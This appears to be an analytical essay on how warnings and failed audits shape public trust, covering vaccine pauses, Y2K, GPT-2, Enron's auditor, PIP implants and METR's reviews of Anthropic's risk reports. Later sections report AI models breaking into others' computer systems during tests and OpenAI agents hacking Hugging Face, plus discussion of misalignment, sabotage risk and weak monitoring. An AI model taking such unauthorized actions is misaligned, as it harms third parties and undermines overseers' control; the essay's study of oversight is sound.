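In March 2021, European regulators had to choose between risking a false alarm and risking missing a real danger, after doctors reported unusual blood clots in a small number of people who had received AstraZeneca's Covid-19 vaccine. Denmark suspended the vaccine on 11 March, and Germany, France, Italy and Spain did so within days. On 18 March the European Medicines Agency said the benefits outweighed the risks, and most countries resumed using it, many of them only for older people. In April the agency confirmed the warning by listing the clots as a very rare side effect.

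According to YouGov, the share of people who thought the vaccine was safe fell between February and March from 59 to 38 per cent in Spain and from 54 to 36 per cent in Italy. In Britain, which did not suspend the vaccine, 77 per cent still thought it was safe, but the comparison is imperfect because a British university had developed the vaccine and millions of people there had already received it. The scare did not noticeably reduce confidence in the Pfizer and Moderna vaccines.

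American regulators acted even faster over the Johnson & Johnson vaccine. On 13 April they recommended a pause after six cases of a similar clotting disorder among nearly seven million recipients, and lifted it ten days later. In a survey that month by KFF, a health research organisation, 46 per cent of Americans were confident this vaccine was safe, compared with 69 per cent for Pfizer's and Moderna's. But in an Axios/Ipsos poll, 88 per cent of those who had heard of the pause said the health agencies had acted responsibly.

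The poll measured approval of one decision rather than trust in the agencies, and it did not measure how much people had trusted them beforehand. It still suggests that most people accept an early warning when the regulator explains it, even if they then avoid the product. This fits White and Eiser's experiments, in which caution and openness both raised trust.

The effect on vaccination in general is harder to establish. Daily doses in the United States peaked around the time of the pause and then fell. They would probably have fallen anyway, because many of the people most eager to be vaccinated had already had a dose, though some commentators blamed the regulators. In KFF's surveys, the share of adults who had been vaccinated or wanted to be as soon as possible rose slightly, from 61 per cent in March to 64 per cent in April. Denmark stopped using the AstraZeneca vaccine altogether, and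 by September more than 80 per cent of people there over 12 were fully vaccinated.

The outcome was far better than after the warning about the dengue vaccine Dengvaxia in the Philippines. This is probably partly because regulators themselves warned about the clots within weeks, and because worried people could choose a different vaccine.

An experiment by Michael Bang Petersen and colleagues offers some support for this kind of openness. In 2020 they showed more than 13,000 Danes and Americans different descriptions of a possible Covid-19 vaccine. Frank descriptions of its drawbacks made people less willing to take it but increased their trust in health authorities. Vague reassurance lowered that trust without making people more willing to be vaccinated. A regulator may therefore have to accept that fewer people will use one product if it wants to be believed about the next one.

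### When a heeded warning looks false

Anyone can check a tornado warning afterwards, because taking shelter doesn't affect whether the tornado comes. Product warnings are harder to check, since heeding them can prevent the harm that would have shown they were right.

In the earlier example, the overseer warned about 125 systems, of which 80 were dangerous. If the makers withdraw all 125, the only harm comes from the 20 dangerous systems that the overseer cleared. A person who judged only by visible harm would conclude that the overseer had warned about the safe systems and approved the dangerous ones. If the makers instead repaired the systems and made nine in ten of the dangerous ones safe, 8 of the 125 would still do harm. To that person, 94 per cent of the warnings would appear false, although only 36 per cent were.

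The "millennium bug" is the best-known case. In the 1990s engineers warned that many computers, which stored years as two digits, would fail when 1999 became 2000. Companies and governments spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs, few serious failures followed, and many people decided the danger had been imaginary. The repairs removed real faults, but countries that had prepared much less also had few serious problems, which suggests some of the spending was unnecessary.

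One way to check a warning that people heeded is to look at what happened where others did not heed it. Britain kept using the AstraZeneca vaccine and recorded more cases of the clotting disorder, which helped confirm that the countries that stopped had responded to a real danger. An overseer can also publish the fault it found, so that people can judge the evidence behind the warning without waiting for harm. This may be difficult with AI, because a detailed account of a weakness could help someone exploit it.

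### GPT-2 as a remembered false alarm

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write several fluent paragraphs. It at first released only a much smaller version, saying it was worried about malicious uses such as fake news, impersonation and spam. Some researchers accused the company of exaggerating the danger for publicity. OpenAI released larger versions in stages and the full model in November, when it said it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far". Sceptics have cited the episode ever since as an example of an AI company raising a false alarm.

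OpenAI's warning about GPT-2 was a false alarm. Withholding the full model doesn't explain the lack of major harm, because none followed after anyone could download it from November 2019. However, OpenAI had been fairly careful. It described what people might do with the model, without predicting that they would, and called its decision to withhold it an experiment. The warning looks better if applied to language models in general, since people have used later, more capable ones for fraud and propaganda.

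Nobody seems to have measured whether OpenAI's warning about GPT-2 made people less willing to believe later ones. Few members of the public had heard of OpenAI in 2019, so any lasting effect is probably strongest among researchers, journalists and officials. The warning also came from the model's maker, not an overseer. Believing that companies exaggerate dangers to advertise their products gives someone no reason to doubt a government inspector, unless they see everyone who warns about AI as part of the same group.

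### The warnings of autumn 2026

More recent warnings have been far graver. In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #81* (September 2026) also reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the risk of extinction within a decade above 10 per cent, though he judged current models low-risk. In November, according to Forbes Australia, the AI researcher Paul Christiano told a Toronto audience that the risk of an AI takeover within three years was high.

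Direct experiments on whether people believe warnings like these are lacking, so applying the research on storms, nuclear plants and vaccines to them requires inference. All three people work or have worked on making AI safe, but none was speaking for a regulator. The public may still treat such statements much as it treats an overseer's warnings.

President Donald Trump called the fear that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported on 14 September. Calling it a hoax is more damaging than calling the warnings mistaken, because it accuses the people who give them of dishonesty. In the terms of Trainor's interviews, it presents a warning as an unjustified false alarm before anyone can know the outcome. Someone who believes that the warners would raise the alarm about 80 per cent of dangerous systems and 80 per cent of safe ones learns nothing from a warning, so their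 estimate of the risk stays at the 10 per cent they started with.

A resignation is some evidence against that accusation, because people are less likely to give up a job over a danger they invented, but they can be sincere and still be wrong. Most voters do not seem to have accepted the president's view. In an October Reuters/Ipsos poll, a majority said the administration was taking AI's risks too lightly. Trump's tone had softened by early November, when Reuters quoted him as saying "I don't mind guardrails".

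The passage of time may do more harm to these warnings than the president's reply. If Hubinger is right and the risk is a little over 10 per cent, there is still nearly a 90 per cent chance that the decade will pass without a catastrophe. Suppose Maya thinks it equally likely that the true risk is 10 per cent or 1 per cent. If nothing happens, her belief in the higher figure should fall only from 50 to 48 per cent:

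(0.5 × 0.90) / (0.5 × 0.90 + 0.5 × 0.99) ≈ 0.48

Many people would probably treat ten quiet years as proof that the warning was false. LeClerc's students made better use of advice when they also saw the probability, so warners have reason to give a figure instead of saying only that disaster is possible. But those students had 60 nights to learn what a 20 per cent chance means in practice. Nobody can learn about extinction through repeated experience, and ten uneventful years are barely evidence against a warning of it, so the public has little means of checking such a warning.

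Hubinger's statement warned about future systems and came close to declaring present ones safe. If the research on trust in messages about danger and safety applies here, people who already distrust AI will find the warning easier to believe than the reassurance. The incidents of 2026 should widen that gap, because every visible failure makes danger seem more common and reassurance less reliable.

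## What does one failed audit do to the credibility of other audits?

An audit usually ends in a clean report, and after an auditor misses a problem, people have reason to doubt its next clean report. Audit firms also have many clean reports in use at once, so when one audit turns out to have been worthless, everyone who relies on the firm's others must decide whether those could have failed the same way. Investors risk money on that decision, so financial auditing provides some of the best measurements of how far distrust spreads.

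### What an auditor vouches for

A company's auditor gives an opinion on whether its yearly accounts are a fair picture of its finances. Auditors offer only "reasonable assurance", because they test samples of transactions and a determined fraudster can deceive them. The opinion also doesn't cover whether the business is any good, and a company with accurate accounts can still go bankrupt.

A company pays for its own audit, although the people who rely on it are mostly shareholders and lenders. An auditor who refuses to approve the accounts may lose the client. But an auditor known for approving anything has little of value to sell, and economists have long argued that this keeps auditors careful.

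The argument works only if outsiders can tell good auditors from bad ones, which is difficult. Auditors can read contracts, question staff and ask banks to confirm balances. Shareholders see little more than the published opinion, and its wording is nearly the same for every company that passes. They usually learn how careful an audit was only after the audited company collapses.

### Arthur Andersen after Enron

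Enron, an energy company in Houston, went bankrupt in December 2001 after hiding large debts. Its auditor was Arthur Andersen, then one of the five biggest accounting firms in the world. Enron paid Andersen $52 million in 2000, more than half of it for work other than auditing. According to *Did the waste management audit failures signal lower firm-wide audit quality* (2011), the US financial regulator had already accused Andersen of issuing false and misleading reports on another client, Waste Management, and had obtained a permanent injunction against further violations. On 10 January 2002, Andersen admitted that its staff had destroyed a significant number of Enron documents.

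Chaney and Philipich (2002), in *Shredded Reputation*, examined what happened to the share prices of Andersen's other clients. They used an event study, which compares a share's actual return with the return it would probably have had without the news. For each day:

abnormal return = R − (a + b × M)

R is the share's return and M is the return of the whole market. Researchers estimate a and b from earlier months to show how the share normally moves with the market. If a is zero and b is 1.2, the share should fall by 1.2 per cent when the market falls by 1 per cent. If the share falls by 3.2 per cent instead, the abnormal return is −2 per cent. Researchers add up these abnormal returns over a few days and average them across companies, so that news about any single company has less effect on the result.

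In the three days after Andersen admitted shredding documents, its other clients had statistically significant negative abnormal returns. Chaney and Philipich concluded that investors had lowered their opinion of Andersen's audits in general. This looks like a typical spillover, since clients of the Houston office, which had audited Enron, lost more than the rest.

But an event study adjusts only for market-wide movements. Suppose 15 per cent of Andersen's clients were energy companies, compared with 5 per cent of its competitors' clients, and other news lowered energy shares by 6 per cent that week. Shares in Andersen's clients would fall by 0.9 per cent on average, and shares in its competitors' clients by 0.3 per cent, even if nobody had heard about the shredding.

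*The market reaction to Arthur Andersen's role in the Enron scandal* (Nelson, Price and Rountree, 2008) attributes the difference in returns to falling oil prices and industry mix, not to a loss of reputation. Oil prices fell sharply in the same days, and Andersen's clients were in different industries, on the whole, from those of the other big firms. This explanation also covers the Houston result, since Houston is the centre of the American oil industry.

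This objection seriously weakens the best-known evidence that one failed audit discredits others. But investors may still have lost some trust in Andersen, which could be hard to detect in a week when oil prices moved so much.

Studying a later date avoids the oil problem but introduces another. On 14 March 2002, prosecutors announced criminal charges against Andersen. Krishnamurthy, Zhou and Zhou (2006), in *Auditor Reputation, Auditor Independence, and the Stock-Market Impact of Andersen's Indictment*, found that shares in Andersen's clients fell on the news, and fell further when the fees a client paid gave investors reason to doubt Andersen's independence. Chaney and Philipich, who studied January, could not show an effect of independence.

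By March, though, investors had reasons to sell unrelated to the quality of past audits. Andersen might collapse, which would force its clients to find and pay for a new auditor and leave their shareholders without a wealthy firm to sue if the accounts proved false. The larger fall among clients with worrying fees is harder to explain this way, so it is the better evidence of distrust.

A jury convicted Andersen of obstructing justice in June 2002, and the firm stopped auditing public companies that summer. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, too late to save the firm.

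### KPMG in Germany

After an audit failure, shares in the auditor's clients can fall because investors distrust the auditor or because they may no longer be able to sue it for losses. German law made it possible to separate these explanations. It strictly limited how much auditors had to pay for negligence, and shareholders could rarely sue them successfully, so the loss of a potential defendant could explain very little of any fall in Germany.

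*Does Auditor Reputation Matter?* (Weber, Willenborg and Zhang, 2008) studied such a failure. ComROAD, a German company that sold navigation and traffic systems, had invented nearly all its revenue, much of it from a Hong Kong partner that did not exist. KPMG, another of the big accounting firms, had approved the accounts. The fraud came to light in early 2002.

KPMG's other German clients had abnormal returns of about −3 per cent around the main events of the scandal. The losses were larger for companies whose investors had a greater need for a good audit. More clients than usual also dropped KPMG that year.

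A fall of 3 per cent can reflect a considerable loss of trust. If investors expect false accounts to halve a company's value, the fall corresponds to their thinking the accounts six percentage points more likely to be false. The German scandal broke while Enron was making investors everywhere nervous about auditors, but that should have affected clients of KPMG's competitors too. The German case is therefore stronger evidence than the American one that a failure can damage the credibility of a firm's other audits.

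Evidence from Taiwan also supports this. In a master's thesis, *Study of Auditor Reputation under the Dual Attestation System in Taiwan*, Tseng (2014) looked at the audit failures at Procomp, Summit and Rebar. Clients of the audit firms involved did significantly worse on the stock market than other companies.

*Auditor Credibility Impairment Spillovers* reviews the research on Andersen and reports little evidence that its collapse lowered investors' trust in other auditors. Investors apparently treated an audit firm more like a brand than like one of many interchangeable algorithms.

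Politicians distinguished less between audit firms. In July 2002, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which created a public body to inspect every firm that audits listed companies and banned auditors from selling many other services to the companies they audit. American accountants had largely policed themselves until then. The whole profession lost authority with the government, as British doctors did after Bristol and Shipman.

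### A certificate for breast implants

Patients are in a weaker position than investors, because they cannot sell an implant when they start to doubt its certificate. Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company, filled many of its breast implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the medical gel it had declared. The French medicines regulator discovered the fraud in March 2010, when it inspected the factory after reports of an unusually high number of ruptures. About 300,000 women worldwide had received PIP implants. PIP's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, later went to prison for fraud.

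The implants carried the CE mark, which a manufacturer needs to sell medical devices in the European Union. For riskier devices, the manufacturer must first get a certificate from a notified body, a private inspection company that a government has authorised. PIP chose and paid its notified body, the large German certifier TÜV Rheinland. A patient could easily have taken the mark to mean somebody independent had tested the implants.

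TÜV Rheinland's main job was to examine PIP's quality system, the procedures the company was supposed to follow to control its own production. It also had to examine the implants' design documents and visit periodically to check that PIP was following its procedures. It visited eight times between 1998 and 2008, always with notice, so PIP's staff could hide the industrial silicone before the inspectors came. TÜV Rheinland did not test the implants or examine the company's business records, which might have shown that PIP was buying too little medical gel for the number of implants it sold.

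Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient who had her PIP implants removed, sued the certifier, TÜV Rheinland, for €40,000. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that notified bodies had no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or read business records, but had to take all necessary steps once they had evidence that a device might not meet the requirements. Germany's highest civil court then rejected Schmitt's claim because the lower courts had found nothing that should have made TÜV Rheinland suspicious. In a different case in 2020, the same court decided that a certifier could in principle owe patients compensation and sent the case back to a lower court.

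French courts were harder on the certifier, though their rulings conflicted for years. A court in Toulon held TÜV Rheinland liable in 2013, an appeal court reversed the decision in 2015, and France's highest civil court overturned that reversal in 2018. In 2021 the Paris court of appeal found that TÜV Rheinland had been negligent. The company maintained throughout that PIP had deceived it too.

PIP's deception only partly excuses TÜV Rheinland, because the certifier announced its visits in advance, which made it easy to deceive. It relied heavily on the manufacturer's honesty, as the FAA did with Boeing.

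The German judgments also gave patients reason to trust all certificates of this kind less, including those from companies that had never certified PIP. If TÜV Rheinland had done what the rules required, any certifier could have followed the same rules and missed the same fraud. When an auditor breaks the rules, its failure gives patients more reason to distrust that auditor in particular.

European governments changed the rules for every certifier. From 2013 the European Commission told certifiers, known as notified bodies, to make unannounced visits, and a regulation that took full effect in 2021 requires one at least every five years. Certifiers must also test product samples, and teams of officials from several countries examine the certifiers. Nobody seems to have measured whether patients' trust in other certified devices fell after the scandal or rose after the reform.

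### Auditing an AI company

AI auditors have neither the long-established standards of accountants nor the legal powers of a medicines regulator. The best-known outside evaluator is METR, an American nonprofit that studies whether AI developers could lose control of their systems. It has reviewed several reports in which the AI company Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophe from its models was low.

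Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) includes a long argument about misalignment, in which an AI system pursues aims its developers did not intend. The report makes eight main claims, including that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities and that the company's safeguards would probably prevent the worst outcomes. Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) notes that the rating had been "very low" in February.

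On 20 October, METR published its assessment, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right about the level of risk, but they thought so mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and much less because of the company's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

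A newspaper could accurately report this review as "Evaluator agrees risk is low" or as "Evaluator finds safety case inadequate". The difference matters most if a model later causes harm, because readers of the first headline would think METR had missed the danger, while readers of the second would know it had warned that the evidence could not rule the danger out.

Jurkovic and colleagues also describe the limits of their review, which they call "relatively lightweight" and say they based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto publication or remove any part of the review, though it removed nothing, and METR made only minor changes in response to its comments. A veto can affect what the public learns even if the company never uses it, because evaluators may soften their language in advance and outsiders can't tell whether they did. Disclosing the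 veto at least lets readers take it into account.

METR has not simply endorsed Anthropic's conclusions. The table compares four of its reviews.

| METR's review | Anthropic's position | METR's response |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Risk of sabotage by its models is very low | Agreed |
| May 2026 | Catastrophic risk from models automating research is very low | The report did not adequately support this |
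| October 2026 | Catastrophic risk from misalignment is low | Probably right, but the evidence was inadequate |
| November 2026 | Catastrophic risk from automated AI research is low | Agreed, but the models may already have crossed a warning threshold |

The first row comes from METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), and the second from the original version of a review that METR (2026) later updated. The last comes from METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), in which METR thought it plausible that Anthropic's July models had crossed the company's own early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. Five days later, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met the threshold, though it based this on models it expected to build, not those it already had.

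### Access and secrecy

An evaluator can learn more only by seeing more of what a company keeps private, and the public then has to take more on trust. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. It said it could not publish everything relevant to safety because some of the information would help malicious users or competitors, so evaluators would see the evidence and tell the public their conclusions.

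METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) was the first large assessment under the new arrangement. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, but METR was free to share its main conclusions about risk, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers know roughly what is missing, but they can't check whether it supports the estimate.

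Preparing for an outside review can still uncover problems that a company's own checks missed. In July 2026, Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of its models' test runs and found three cases in which a model had broken into somebody else's computer systems. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), staff found a fourth case while collecting records to share with METR for its review. The first search had overlooked a whole set of tests with internet access.

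The same four incidents show when people are right to generalise from one failed evaluation to others. All four happened in tests built by one outside partner. The tests were supposed to be cut off from the internet, but a setup mistake left them connected. Someone who learned of the first incident had good reason to suspect the partner's other tests, but much less reason to suspect anyone else's. AI companies often share evaluators and test suppliers, so a single mistake could undermine assessments of several companies. METR, for example, has worked with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon.

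### The dismissals at OpenAI

Auditors depend on employees who are willing to tell them what is going on. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI asked METR to investigate its agents' hack of Hugging Face, and METR published a detailed report in late August. Around the end of September, OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Korbak and Balesni had worked on the investigation, and that Korbak was METR's technical contact at the company.

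OpenAI said the three had broken clear rules on handling sensitive information. It told Forlini it had found a pattern of misconduct by all three, and did not connect the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face hack. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) quotes the company's statement that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

The three gave a different account in a joint letter and in separate posts. Korbak said OpenAI had told him, though not in writing, that the reason was how he communicated with METR. He replied that talking to METR was his job. Wang said the company had accused her of opening an executive's email, but that the company had given her access to it for recruiting. She said she had asked IT to remove the access when she no longer needed it, and IT had not done so. Balesni believed they had lost their jobs for putting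 safety before the company's short-term interests. The letter denied that they had leaked information to the press or done anything improper in their dealings with METR.

Outsiders cannot tell which account is right because OpenAI has not published the details of the alleged violations. Both could be partly true, since an employee can break a confidentiality rule while giving an auditor information it needs. Whether that is misconduct depends on the rule's terms and the company's agreement with the auditor.

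The dispute could affect OpenAI's future audits whichever account is right. The three wrote that they feared the company would use their dismissal to end its work with METR or restrict auditors' access. They also said that colleagues had become afraid to speak. Suppose an auditor finds 80 per cent of serious problems when staff talk freely and 50 per cent when they are cautious, and never reports a problem that isn't there. Someone who thinks there is a 20 per cent chance of a serious problem should lower that to about 5 per cent after a clean report if staff talked freely, but only to about 11 per cent if they were cautious. The second report is weaker evidence, even if the auditor is just as honest and skilled, because employees told the auditor less.

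OpenAI could limit this effect without revealing personal details. For example, it could let METR say publicly whether its access had changed and whether staff could still speak to METR privately.

### Do labels make people trust AI?

Few people will read a METR review, but many more might notice a label saying a system has passed an audit. In *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI* (2023), Scharowski, Benk and colleagues interviewed 12 people and then surveyed 302 about such labels. A label increased people's trust in AI systems and their willingness to use them, particularly when the stakes were high. The interviewees thought a label could ease worries about privacy and the use of their data, but it did less to settle doubts about how well a system performs.

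*In Seal We Trust?* (Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues, 2024) reports a preregistered online experiment in which seals of approval generally had no effect on trust in an AI system. The seals did raise trust among participants who trusted the institution that issued them. Participants most wanted seals showing that somebody had verified the system, although they understood this type least.

If a seal works only for people who trust its issuer, as the second result suggests, then a scandal that discredits the issuer should make its seals useless on every product, including the sound ones. This is an inference, because people who already trusted the issuer may have differed from the rest in other ways, such as being more trusting in general.

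Neither study tested what happens when a certified system fails, and no published experiment seems to have done so. A suitable experiment would show people an AI system with or without a seal, let it fail in half the cases, and then ask about a second system, from a different company, that carries the seal. If trust in the second system fell only when the first had carried the seal, the failure would have damaged the certifier's credibility. If it fell equally without the seal, people would be generalising from one AI system to another, as in the experiments on algorithmic transference.

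### How auditors can limit the damage

When an auditor states clearly what it checked, people can see whether it should have caught a later failure. METR (2026) did this in its June evaluation of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. It ran the model on 38 of its hardest software tasks and said these were not enough to establish the upper limit of the model's abilities. It still judged that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks. If the model later helped someone build a weapon, the evaluation would not have failed, because METR had not claimed to test for that.

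A narrow scope protects an auditor's reputation only if people know about it. Under the rules, TÜV Rheinland's role fell well short of testing implants, which helped it in the German courts. But the women who received the implants saw a mark that didn't mention those limits. An auditor that lets a company advertise an approval as a general guarantee will have trouble citing the approval's limits in its defense later.

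Shareholders could not tell which of Andersen's audits were sound, because all the opinions looked alike. If auditors published their reasoning, outsiders could see whether another audit relied on the method that had failed. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, argues for publishing the reasoning in a personal essay, *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026). Cotra writes that outside scientists must trust evaluators not to lie, but should not have to trust their judgement on difficult questions. Publication would also expose evaluators who were too friendly to the companies. Cotra admits that METR's own report on the Hugging Face hack was not fully open, since it described the methods but not the exact instructions METR gave to the AI tools it used.

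Cotra also doubts that "audit" is the right word yet. Accountants compare a company's books with agreed standards, whereas AI companies' claims about losing control of their systems are mostly too vague for anyone to confirm or refute. This makes it harder for AI evaluators to recover from a mistake. When an accountant misses a fraud, an inquiry can check whether the accountant followed the standards. No such test exists for an AI evaluator who misses a danger, so people may assume the evaluator was negligent rather than unlucky.

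METR's independence is its most disputed quality. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR is not a meaningful check, because it has too few staff and Anthropic can withdraw METR's powers at any time. Some METR employees are also socially close to people at AI companies, and METR works from a research centre that hosts some of them. METR had disclosed these ties itself. Gyges argues that the rules for accountants would probably force METR to withdraw from auditing Anthropic.

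METR has a strong answer to the objection about money. It says that it is funded by donations, has never accepted funding from AI companies, and refuses donations from employees of the leading ones. But it receives a large amount of free use of their models. Andersen, by comparison, earned $52 million from Enron in a year. The objection about power is harder to answer. The law requires public companies to have an audit, so a company that dismisses its accountant must find another, whereas Anthropic chose to give METR access and could decide to have no evaluator at all.

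The share-price evidence gives modest support to the idea that independence limits the damage. In March 2002, Andersen's clients lost more if their fees made its independence doubtful, but the January study found no such pattern.

Open disagreement may be the best evidence outsiders can get that an auditor is independent. Suppose 10 per cent of AI systems are dangerous. If an auditor approves 95 per cent of safe systems and 90 per cent of dangerous ones, its approval lowers the chance that a system is dangerous only from 10 to 9.5 per cent. If a stricter auditor approves 80 per cent of safe systems and 20 per cent of dangerous ones, its approval lowers that chance to 2.7 per cent. The public cannot observe these approval rates directly, but an auditor that sometimes disagrees openly is less likely to be the first kind.

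METR's reviews since May 2026 pass this test better than most certificates would. They have not yet faced a harder test, because METR has mostly criticised Anthropic's reasoning while agreeing that the risk was low. Such criticism embarrasses the company somewhat, but a finding that a model was too dangerous to use could cost it billions of dollars. Until METR reaches such a finding, outsiders will not know whether it would publish it or whether Anthropic would act on it.

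Showing disagreement gives people more reasons to doubt a system that may be safe. Maggetti calls the attitude that regulators should encourage "watchful trust", in which people rely on an institution while continuing to check it. Someone who trusts an auditor this way expects occasional mistakes, so one failed audit gives them less reason to dismiss all the auditor's other work.
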